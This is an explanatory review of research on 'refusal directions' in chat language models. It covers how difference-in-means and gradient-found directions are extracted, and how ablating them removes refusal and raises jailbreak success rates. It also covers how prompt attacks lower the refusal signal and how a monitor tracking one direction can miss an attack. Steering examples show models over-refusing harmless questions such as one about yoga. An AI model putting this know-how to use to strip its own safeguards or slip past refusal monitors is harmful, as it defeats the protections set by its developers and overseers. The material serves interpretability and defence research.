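# Many refusal directions: what suppressing a single one does and does not explain about jailbreaks

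## What is the refusal direction, and how is it supposed to explain jailbreaks?

Developers fine-tune chat models to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks change only the prompt, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or by appending an optimised suffix, which is a string found by automated search. Others alter the model's internal computation, which requires access to the model itself.

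Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that erasing one direction from a model's internal activations was enough to stop it refusing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, argued that prompt jailbreaks do the same thing through the input. The idea is attractive because jailbreak techniques look very different from one another, and if they all worked by lowering the activation along this one direction, defenders would know exactly what to monitor.

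### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

Layers don't replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (a small neural network), which works on each token separately. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Then:

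$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so an early layer can pass information to a later one. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that in two language models, some layers wrote features into a small part of the residual stream and later layers read them.

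Software wraps every request to a chat model in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The markers after the request are the last tokens the model processes before it starts to answer, and refusal researchers treat their position as the answer-start position. These markers are useful to study because they are the same for every request. If the activation on a marker differs between a request for a cake recipe and a request for a bomb recipe, the difference must have come from the request, through attention.

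Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The further an activation points along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers have studied concepts such as sentiment, truth and humour this way. If $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length 1 pointing along the direction, the dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$ gives the amount of the concept in activation $x$. Researchers also use the cosine similarity, which divides this dot product by the length of $x$ and so ranges from −1 to 1.

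### Finding the direction

The method of Arditi and colleagues starts with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They ran the model on all of them, recorded the activations at the answer-start position, and took the average over each group. The candidate refusal direction is the difference in means:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

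Each combination of layer and template token after the request gives one such vector, so each model has many candidates. To choose among them, the researchers tested each one on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless instructions. They picked the vector whose removal most reduced refusal, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it barely changed the model's output on harmless requests. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block the words that open a refusal.

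The token position and layer of the selected direction varied across models. It came from the fifth token from the end at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, the last token at layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, and the last token at layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. "The" refusal direction of a model is therefore the candidate that performed best, and the procedure returns exactly one vector regardless of the model's internal structure.

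With the vector in hand there are two experiments to run. Ablation removes an activation's component along the direction, at every layer and every token:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x$$

Steering adds the whole vector, again at every token but only at the layer it came from:

$$x' = x + r$$

For example, suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (5, 3) on harmful requests and (1, 0) on harmless ones. The difference in means is $r$ = (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\hat{r}$ = (0.8, 0.6).

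A harmful request with activation (6, 2) has a component along $\hat{r}$ of 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. Ablation subtracts 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.8, 3.6) and leaves (1.2, −1.6), whose component along $\hat{r}$ is 0. The component along the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8) is 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = 2 before ablation and is still 2 afterwards. Steering moves an average harmless request from (1, 0) to (5, 3), which is the harmful average.

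In a real model, suppressing the refusal direction leaves other quantities unchanged only at the point of intervention. Later layers compute their contributions from the altered activation, so those quantities can change downstream.

### What ablation and steering did in 2024

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Newer releases have replaced all of them, so the numbers are weak evidence about current models.

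They gave each model 100 harmful instructions and scored the replies for refusal and safety. The refusal score counted replies containing stock phrases of apology or inability. The safety score came from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The scores can disagree because a model can leave out the stock phrases and still produce nothing harmful. For example, one ablated model answered a request for bomb instructions with something close to a recipe for bath salts.

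For Llama-3 8B, ablating the direction cut the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the share of safe replies from 0.97 to 0.15. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The evidence suggests that ablation doesn't just break the model. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the ablated models lost less than 1% on average, with Qwen 7B and Yi 34B as the main exceptions. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. An ablated Llama-3 8B would still write a refusal sentence when a user asked it to repeat one, so ablation doesn't simply block the words of a refusal either.

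To compare their method with other jailbreaks, the researchers used HarmBench, a benchmark with its own classifier for judging whether an attack has worked. They tested six of their 13 models on 159 of its requests. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests that the classifier scored as answered.

| Model | Asked directly, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
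|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 answered far more of the requests when it didn't have its default system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation. The 7B model answered 22.6% of the requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it. For the 70B model, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%.

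The effect of a system prompt depends on the model as well as on the wording. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety rules, while Qwen's is a single bland sentence, but giving Llama-2's prompt to the ablated Qwen models made little difference: Qwen 7B went from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 different system prompts, the ablated Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, against 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues, who ran these tests, left open why the models differ.

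The gap hardly matters for security, because anyone who can edit a model's internals can also delete its system prompt. But it matters a lot for explaining refusal, because ablation removes the direction from every token at every layer, and Llama-2 70B with its system prompt still failed to give a harmful answer about 96% of the time. The direction may fit badly when a system prompt is present, since the chat templates listed for the study don't include one, or the system prompt may engage some other route to refusal. We can't tell which from the HarmBench figures, or whether every failure was a refusal rather than a useless answer.

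Tests on later models make the basic result look less general. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed a single difference-in-means direction from several Qwen models. The attack success rate was 65% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and 80% and 51% on the two smallest Qwen 3 models, but only 7% on Qwen 3 8B and 6% on Qwen 3 14B. All of these models come from one developer, and Winninger says it is unknown how far the finding extends. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that direction-based removal left more refusal in newer Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models than in their predecessors, but not in Mistral Small.

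Training may be part of the reason. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), teaching a model to open its refusals in more varied ways can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken the ablation attack. How well ablating a single direction works would then depend partly on how the developer worded the refusals in the training data.

### Three claims that travel together

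People who cite the 2024 result often have one of three different claims in mind.

The removal claim is that removing one direction is enough to stop a model from refusing. Ablation tests this claim, and it held for most of the 2024 models under the right conditions.

The encoding claim is that the model encodes refusal in that direction and nowhere else.

According to the single-direction account, prompt jailbreaks succeed because they lower the model's activation along the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues made the strongest version of this claim, calling this reduction a universal mechanism shared by adversarial attacks. Arditi and colleagues were more cautious because they had studied one suffix on one model. They called their work an existence proof and allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Their own data give this reading some support,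 since the same direction already separates harmful from harmless requests in base models, which have had no refusal training.

The claims lose precision as later papers cite them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) cites the 2024 work as having shown that refusal in language models runs through "the single direction", then extracts one in the same way from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence against ablation, cites Yu and colleagues for the link between prompt attacks and the representation that ablation exploits, though it keeps the hedge that many jailbreaks "can" suppress that representation. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead wrote that the assumptions behind the single direction and its role in jailbreaks needed further examination, and they found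 cones of directions that control refusal.

The other two claims don't follow from the removal claim. Taking the battery out of a car stops it from starting, but that doesn't show that a car needs only a battery to start, or that every car that won't start has a flat battery.

The two-dimensional example can show the same thing. Suppose the imaginary model refuses only when the component along $\hat{r}$ = (0.8, 0.6) is above 3 and the component along the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8) is above 0.5. The harmful request at (6, 2) has components 6 and 2, so the model refuses it. Ablating $\hat{r}$ changes the components to 0 and 2, so the model answers. Steering the average harmless request from (1, 0) to (5, 3) changes its components to 5.8 and 0.6, so the model refuses. These results match what Arditi and colleagues reported in both 2024 experiments.

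Yet the encoding claim is false in this model, because ablating the direction at right angles to $\hat{r}$ would stop refusal equally well. Difference in means cannot find that direction, because the harmful and harmless averages have the same component along it, 0.6. The single-direction account can also fail. A prompt attack that moves the activation from (6, 2) to (4.8, 3.6) leaves the component along $\hat{r}$ at 6 and reduces the component along the other direction to 0. The model answers, and a monitor that measures only the component along $\hat{r}$ does not detect the attack.

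Perhaps no real model works like this, but ablation and steering could both succeed in one that did. The encoding claim and the single-direction account therefore each need their own evidence.

A result from Yu and colleagues is evidence against the encoding claim holding for language models in general. They retrained three models to refuse harmful requests with the refusal direction removed. Ablation's success rate then fell from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama-3 8B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B, so models can evidently learn to refuse without relying on that direction. The initial 53.3% is also well below the near-total loss of refusal that Arditi and colleagues saw in the same model. Yu and colleagues, however, used different requests and judges, counted harmful answers instead of missing apologies, and set the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless requests instead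 of to zero.

### What the single-direction account predicts

The refusal signal is the activation's component along the refusal direction, measured at the answer-start position. It is high for plain harmful requests and low for harmless ones. If jailbreaks work by lowering this signal, it should drop when a jailbreak succeeds and stay high enough to trigger refusal when one fails. Restoring the signal to its value without the attack should also make the model refuse again.

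There is decent evidence that successful jailbreaks reduce activation along the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues tested four classes of attack on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: optimised suffixes, rewriting by an attacker model, a genetic algorithm that mutates prompts, and templates written by people. For successful attacks, they computed the average shift in activation between the plain request and its attacked version. In all three models, this shift aligned with the reverse of the refusal direction far more than chance would produce. But the analysis left out failed attacks, so it doesn't show whether they shift activations in the same way.

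Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared failed and successful attacks by measuring how far prompts sat from the centre of the harmless prompts, along the line joining the harmful and harmless centres. For optimised suffixes on Llama-2 7B, the distance was 85.0 for the original requests, 72.6 for failed attacks and 45.5 for successful ones, which roughly fits the account. On Llama-3 8B, the distances were 54.4, 41.7 and 39.4, so failed attacks had moved most of the distance that successful ones had. On Gemma 7B, prompts rewritten by an attacker model ended up slightly closer to the harmless centre when they failed than when they succeeded.

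These distances come from a two-dimensional summary of the activations, not from the 2024 refusal direction, so they test the prediction only indirectly. They still rule out its simplest version, in which failed attacks do not change the signal. A version with a threshold is still possible, but on Llama-3 8B the threshold would have to fall in a narrow gap.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured a closely related signal, for harmfulness, at the end of the request. Successful jailbreaks lowered it in most models. But the techniques that lowered it most, distractor tasks and poems, did not have the highest success rates, so the size of the drop gives the account no further support. The study suggests that some jailbreaks may leave the model's recognition of harm intact and instead strengthen its tendency to be helpful enough to prevail.

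Restoring the refusal signal is the most demanding test because it changes the signal instead of just measuring it. Yu and colleagues took prompts that had already jailbroken their models and set the signal to its average on the plain harmful requests. The success rates of all four attack classes fell dramatically, without making the generated text worse. This is the best evidence for the account. It shows that the drop in the signal was necessary for these attacks to succeed, but not that it was sufficient, since an attack could disturb several things at once and fail when any one of them is corrected.

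The result of a restoration test also depends on how strongly the researcher adds the direction. Steering can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so adding the direction strongly enough would produce refusals whether or not the attack had affected it. A fall in attack success also may not mean that the model is refusing. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), adding the direction to Qwen2.5-7B at moderate strength cut the share of answered requests from 100% to 0%, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at four times that strength. Between those strengths, the model often neither answered nor properly refused, and a judge that counts only harmful answers would score those responses as a restored safeguard.

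The prediction has also failed in at least one setting. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that steering along a refusal direction under a strong attack restored no refusals at any strength tried.

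## Can many different directions control refusal?

Difference in means produces one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and researchers keep whichever works best. This method doesn't search for very different directions, so it can't show whether they would work too. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for any direction that had the right effect on a model's answers, and they found many. It is much less clear that these directions correspond to many different mechanisms.

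### Searching for a direction by its effect

The search uses gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts a neural network's weights during training, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only one vector, the candidate refusal direction. It starts with a random guess for that vector, works out which small change would most reduce a measure of error called the loss, makes that change and repeats.

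Wollschläger and colleagues based their loss on two properties that a refusal direction should have. The first, which they call monotonic scaling, is that adding more of the direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting more makes it less likely. The second, surgical ablation, is that removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

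Three loss terms express these properties. The ablation term is large when the model, with the direction removed, still assigns low probability to a compliant answer to a harmful request. The addition term is large when the model, with the direction added, assigns low probability to refusing a harmless request. The retain term is large when removing the direction changes the model's answers to harmless requests. Difference in means has no equivalent of the retain term, so researchers can check for side effects only after computing the direction.

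The search needs both the ablation term and the addition term. On Llama-3 8B, ablating a direction found with the addition term alone had a success rate of only 20%, compared with more than 80% for a reasonable mix of the two terms. Adding a direction can therefore cause refusals even when ablating it does not reliably stop them.

The main comparison covered seven models. The researchers trained on 1,184 harmful requests and as many harmless ones. They tested each direction on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and a separate model scored the answers. The table also shows how many points each model lost on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions on which ablation lowered scores most in 2024.

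| Model | Attack success, no intervention | Attack success, difference in means removed | Attack success, gradient-found direction removed | TruthfulQA points lost, difference in means | TruthfulQA points lost, gradient-found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
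| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4 | 68.5 | 67.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The gradient-found directions are no better than the old ones at stopping refusal, and both average about 72% across the seven models. They do somewhat better than the old ones (about 70% against 66%) when the direction is subtracted at a single layer instead of ablated everywhere, and they lower TruthfulQA scores less in every model. So far, it looks like the search could be finding nearly the same vector as the 2024 direction, with some unrelated components removed.

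The search also works where difference in means works poorly. On Qwen 2.5 7B, only one difference-in-means candidate across all layers and token positions could both induce refusal and keep side effects low. Someone using only that method might well conclude that the model has just one usable refusal direction.

### Refusal cones

To find out whether there are more, Wollschläger and colleagues extended the search from a single direction to a whole region of directions. They looked for $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another, such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights has the two refusal properties. The set of these mixtures is a refusal cone:

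$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With $N$ = 2, the cone is the quarter of a plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$. With $N$ = 3, it is like the space in the corner of a room, where two walls meet the floor. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so $N$ is more informative than a count of directions. Requiring the basis vectors to be perpendicular stops the search from returning several nearly identical directions.

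The weights must be non-negative because each basis vector pushes towards refusal, and a negative weight would reverse its push. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, $p$ and $q$, and the model refuses whenever $p + q$ is above 4. A harmful request has the activation (3, 3), which sums to 6, and a harmless one has (0.5, 0.5), which sums to 1. Let the basis vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1).

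Ablating (1, 0) turns the harmful activation into (0, 3), which lowers the total from 6 to 3, and the model answers. Ablating (0, 1) works equally well. Ablating (0.6, 0.8), a mixture with positive weights, works even better because it leaves (0.48, −0.36), a total of 0.12. But ablating (0.6, −0.8), which differs only in one sign, gives (3.36, 2.52). The total falls only from 6 to 5.88, and the model still refuses.

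Steering leads to the same conclusion. Adding four times (0.6, 0.8) to the harmless request raises its total from 1 to 6.6, so the model refuses, while adding four times (0.6, −0.8) instead lowers the total from 1 to 0.2.

In the experiments, the researchers drew 256 random directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. When they steered with directions from the Qwen 2.5 cones, most induced refusal, even in the high-dimensional cones, so inducing refusal seems to be much easier than suppressing it.

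"Up to five dimensions in all models" means that the search returned five-dimensional cones containing many effective directions. The formal definition is stricter and requires every direction in a cone to work. No fixed threshold separates a working cone from a broken one, and in every size of Qwen 2.5, the worst directions got much weaker as the number of dimensions grew. On Gemma 2 2B, their effectiveness dropped sharply at five dimensions, and Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that this model probably doesn't support a cone larger than four.

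Within the Qwen 2.5 family, success rates fell faster with dimension in the smaller models than in the larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because the larger models' activations have more entries, with 5,120 in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from four models by one developer, and many other things change with size.

They also tested whether different directions in a cone have different effects. For each harmful request to Gemma 2 2B, they drew several directions from its four-dimensional cone, ablated each in turn and kept the most successful answer. For comparison, they ablated a single direction found with gradients, randomly sampled the same number of answers and again kept the best. The cone directions succeeded more often when there were few attempts, but this advantage faded with more attempts as the randomness of sampling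 dominated. Across cones of different sizes, the success rate of the best answer rose with dimension until it levelled off at four dimensions.

Wollschläger and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions capture complementary aspects of refusal. The result shows that when one direction fails on a request, another can work in its place, but it doesn't settle whether there is more than one mechanism. The made-up model helps with that question because it refuses based on a single number, the total $p + q$.

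For a harmful request at (5.5, 0.5), ablating (1, 0) leaves a total of 0.5, so the model answers, while ablating (0, 1) leaves 5.5, so it refuses. The results are reversed for a request at (0.5, 5.5). Trying both directions on each request and keeping the better result therefore gets more answers than using either one alone, even though the model makes only one decision.

In a model of this kind, the worst directions also weaken as the cone's dimension grows. If the same total of 6 is spread over five entries of 1.2 each, ablating a single entry leaves 4.8, which is above the threshold, so the model refuses. Ablating the equal mixture of all five still takes the total to 0. Ablation therefore becomes less effective for directions at the edge of the cone but works as well as before for the middle. This doesn't prove that real models add up one total, but the cone results alone can't rule it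 out.

### Representational independence

A stronger case for several mechanisms would need directions that don't interfere with one another. The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, so within a single layer, ablating one leaves the components along the others unchanged.

Ablating one direction, $s$, can change the component along a perpendicular direction, $r$, one layer later, because a layer can read from $s$ and write to $r$. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along $s$ and 2 along $r$, and the next layer adds half the $s$ component to $r$. The component along $r$ normally rises to 4. If $s$ has been ablated, the layer has nothing to add, so the component along $r$ stays at 2, half its normal value.

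Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction for Gemma 2 2B that was perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations on 128 harmful instructions at every layer. Ablating the new direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in the later layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction weakened the new one. In two other models, tested on a different set of harmful requests, ablating a perpendicular refusal direction also strongly affected the difference-in-means direction.

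They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Write $x^{(l)}$ for the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $x^{(l)}_{-s}$ for the activation at the same layer in a run that ablates $s$ at every layer. Two directions $r$ and $s$ are representationally independent over a set of layers $L$ if, for every layer $l$ in $L$:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-s}, r\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, s\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-r}, s\big)$$

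In words, ablating either direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the model's activations. The check covers the layer where the ablation starts and later layers, so it detects indirect effects that testing only for perpendicularity would miss.

No search will satisfy these equations exactly, so the researchers added a penalty for violating them. They applied it only to the first 90% of layers, because enforcing it closer to the output constrained the model's answers too much. In their results, "independent" means that a direction barely affects the others over most of the network.

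Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions. They started from the difference-in-means direction and searched for a refusal direction independent of it, then for another independent of both, and so on. Because the results varied a lot between runs, they trained five candidates for each new direction and kept the best. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, they counted at least five independent directions in Gemma 2 2B whose ablation worked significantly better than ablating a random vector. The published version extends the experiment to other models but refers only to "multiple" directions, without giving a number.

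Beating a random vector is a fairly weak test, though. Removing the first independent direction had a success rate of roughly 36%, apparently on Gemma 2 2B, where removing the difference-in-means direction reached 78.6%. An optimised suffix aimed at that independent direction did about as well, so ordinary text can influence it. Success rates declined for directions found later in the search.

Wollschläger and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. The search may get harder because every new direction has to satisfy more constraints than the one before, in which case the count of five reflects the difficulty of the search more than the structure of the model. Or the model may contain only a limited number of directions that contribute to refusal independently. The directions inside a refusal cone would then have to depend on one another in nonlinear ways, and refusal would have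 fewer independent parts than the size of the cones suggests.

### Several handles on one mechanism?

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal. But their condition for independence covers only how strongly the activations express each direction, which leaves open what the model does with them afterwards. Two light switches in a hallway can move independently and still control the same lamp. Similarly, two directions could meet this condition and still affect refusal through the same mechanism.

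The made-up model works like the hallway if a later layer reads the total $p + q$ and writes its decision along some third direction. Ablating either $p$ or $q$ leaves the component along the other unchanged. Ablation shortens the activation, so the cosine similarities would change, but only very slightly in a vector with thousands of other entries. Ablating either direction can switch refusal off, even though both contribute to the same decision.

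The training method makes this worry more serious. The loss needs examples of the answers a successful direction should produce, which the researchers generated with the difference-in-means direction. They ablated it to get answers to harmful requests, recording the first 30 tokens of each, and steered with it to get refusals of harmless requests. Every later direction, including those meant to be independent, was trained to make the model reproduce these same answers.

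Such a search may well favour new directions that affect the same computation as the old one. A direction that made the model comply in a different style, or that took effect only after the opening sentence, would score poorly. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and they suggest using more varied targets or a judge that rewards any successful answer.

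However, the shared targets may matter less than they first appear to. Answers to harmful requests tend to open in similar ways, whatever made the model comply. If a model had two unrelated mechanisms that could each block an answer, disabling either one could produce much the same opening sentence. Shared targets make the search more likely to settle on one mechanism, but they don't guarantee it.

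The search also found directions independent of the difference in means that suppressed refusal at least some of the time, which the single-total model does not easily explain. In that model, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations is (2.5, 2.5). The only direction perpendicular to it is (1, −1), which contributes nothing to the total, so ablating it has no effect.

A single total can explain this only if difference in means misses part of what feeds into it. It easily could, because it picks up every average difference between two sets of prompts, including differences in topic and wording that may have nothing to do with refusal. The directions left over would then control only part of the total, which fits a success rate of 36% better than one of 79%. Separate mechanisms for different requests would also fit the 36% rate.

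Research on steering in general gives another reason to doubt that different directions imply different mechanisms. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't identify a steering vector uniquely. For small interventions, the effect of adding $\alpha$ times a vector $v$ to an activation is approximately linear:

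$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

Here $o$ is the list of the model's scores for possible next tokens, $o_0$ is the same list without steering, and $J$ is a matrix of how much each score responds to each entry of the activation. If a vector $v_0$ has no effect on the scores ($J v_0 = 0$), then $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same output. In the made-up model, (4, 0) and (0, 4) both raise the total by 4. These two vectors are perpendicular, and adding their difference, (4, −4), does not change the total.

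To test the idea, they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B along five traits, such as formality and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the trait scores little. The average effect size was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, and effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. On Llama, the two sentiment vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but the difference in sentiment scores was still small.

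The mathematics is more convincing than the experiments. Adding a random vector of length 1 won't change much if the steering vector is far longer, and two vectors will produce similar scores if neither has much effect. $J$ also differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector that makes no difference to one request may matter for another. The traits tested didn't include refusal. The argument covers adding vectors but not ablation, where the amount removed depends on how much of the direction the activation already contains. At least for steering, though, two directions that look unrelated can have the same effect for the same reason.

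### How many directions are needed?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control it reliably. To count as control, adding the directions must cause the behaviour and ablating them must suppress it.

If the steering dimensionality is $t$, adding directions should strengthen control, or at least not weaken it, until there are $t$ of them. Any further directions should add little or nothing. The definition doesn't specify how small a gain counts as "little", so determining $t$ takes some judgement.

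The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on two kinds of refusal. In safety refusal, the kind the rest of this literature studies, a model declines a harmful request because of its training. In general refusal, a model declines because an instruction tells it to turn down every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion.

For each kind, the researchers built 200 contrasting pairs and recorded the difference in activation at the last token of each pair. For safety refusal, a pair consisted of a harmful and a harmless request. For general refusal, it consisted of the same harmless question followed either by a refusal or by a helpful answer. They then summarised the 200 differences with one, two, three or five directions, using three methods:

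- K-means groups the differences into clusters and takes the centre of each. With one cluster, this is just difference in means.
- Singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of the differences, average included.
- Principal component analysis subtracts the average first and finds the directions along which the differences vary most.

The steering tests used 50 harmless questions. The ablation tests used 50 prompts in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything. The models answered each prompt three times. A judge model counted a response as a success only if it showed the intended change in behaviour and was coherent, so gibberish did not count.

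In both models, a single direction was enough to control safety refusal. Adding it brought refusal close to the ceiling, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, with or without the extra safety instruction. Using more directions brought little improvement, and on Qwen, ablating three or five began to make the answers less coherent.

More than one direction could control refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues had found. K-means and singular value decomposition gave effective control on both Qwen and Llama, while principal component analysis did so only on Qwen.

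The study compares how well these directions work but not the angles between them, so it is hard to judge how different they are. K-means with one cluster and singular value decomposition could easily give nearly the same vector, since both keep the average difference, which is likely to be large. Principal component analysis removes that average, so its success on Qwen is the most interesting case. Its failure on Llama suggests that some models may have fewer alternative directions than others.

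The result for safety refusal also has limited precision. With 50 prompts and a success rate around 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points if the three answers to a prompt tend to agree, so a second route to refusal that affected only one request in thirty could go unnoticed.

Both models are also fairly old. Winninger removed one direction from Qwen 3 8B and got an attack success rate of 7%, so one dimension may not be enough in newer models. Alternatively, difference in means may just pick a poor direction for them.

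By contrast, even five directions didn't reliably control general refusal. On Llama, adding directions from K-means stopped helping much after three, while ablation was ineffective in all four settings. On Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but seriously damaged the coherence of its answers. Ablating the directions for safety refusal also did little to suppress general refusal.

Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal. That may be right, but they extracted the two sets of directions differently, which weakens the comparison. They took the safety refusal directions from the last token of a request, before the model answers, and the general refusal directions from the last token of a finished answer. Directions from the end of an answer may represent the presence of a refusal in the text and have little to do with the model's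 decision to refuse.

By default, the researchers also ablated only the middle third of the layers, and an instruction to refuse everything might act partly outside that range. So when five directions fail to control general refusal, it could be because six or more are needed, or because these were the wrong five. The safety result is easier to interpret because a single direction succeeded in that case.

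The two studies' findings on safety refusal are compatible. Wollschläger and colleagues counted the directions that can control refusal, while Wang and colleagues asked how many are needed to control it. Neither number measures how many mechanisms produce refusal. In the made-up model, infinitely many directions can control refusal, and any one of them is enough.

If ablating one direction stops a model from refusing a particular request, and ablating an independent direction on its own also stops it, then the refusal depended on both directions and neither is a backup for the other. If one were a backup, the model would keep refusing after either ablation alone and would comply only when both directions were ablated at once.

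A search that rewards directions for stopping refusal on their own is poorly suited to finding backup directions. If backups exist, their effect would appear mainly in the requests the model still refuses after an ablation. For the first independent direction, the attack failed on roughly 64% of requests, but that rate alone doesn't show whether a backup maintained refusal or the ablated direction had too little effect on it.

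## Do different kinds of refusal use different directions?

Most research on refusal directions is about safety refusals, but models also decline when asked to transcribe a recording they can't hear, name the author of a novel that doesn't exist, or summarise a document the user forgot to attach. If each kind of refusal had its own direction, what is usually called "the" refusal direction would be only the direction for safety refusals.

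Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts. They found that the directions differ considerably, but adding almost any of them makes a model refuse more in much the same way.

### Eleven sets of prompts

The prompts came from four public benchmarks and cover four broad types of refusal:

- **Safety and content policy:** general harmful requests from WildGuardMix; hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice from SorryBench; and unsafe requests from CoCoNot.
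- **Missing capability:** CoCoNot requests for things a text model can't do, and "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person with a body or a past.
- **Underspecified requests:** CoCoNot requests that are incomplete, or too indeterminate to answer.
- **Over-refusal:** prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, mixed with truly unsafe ones.

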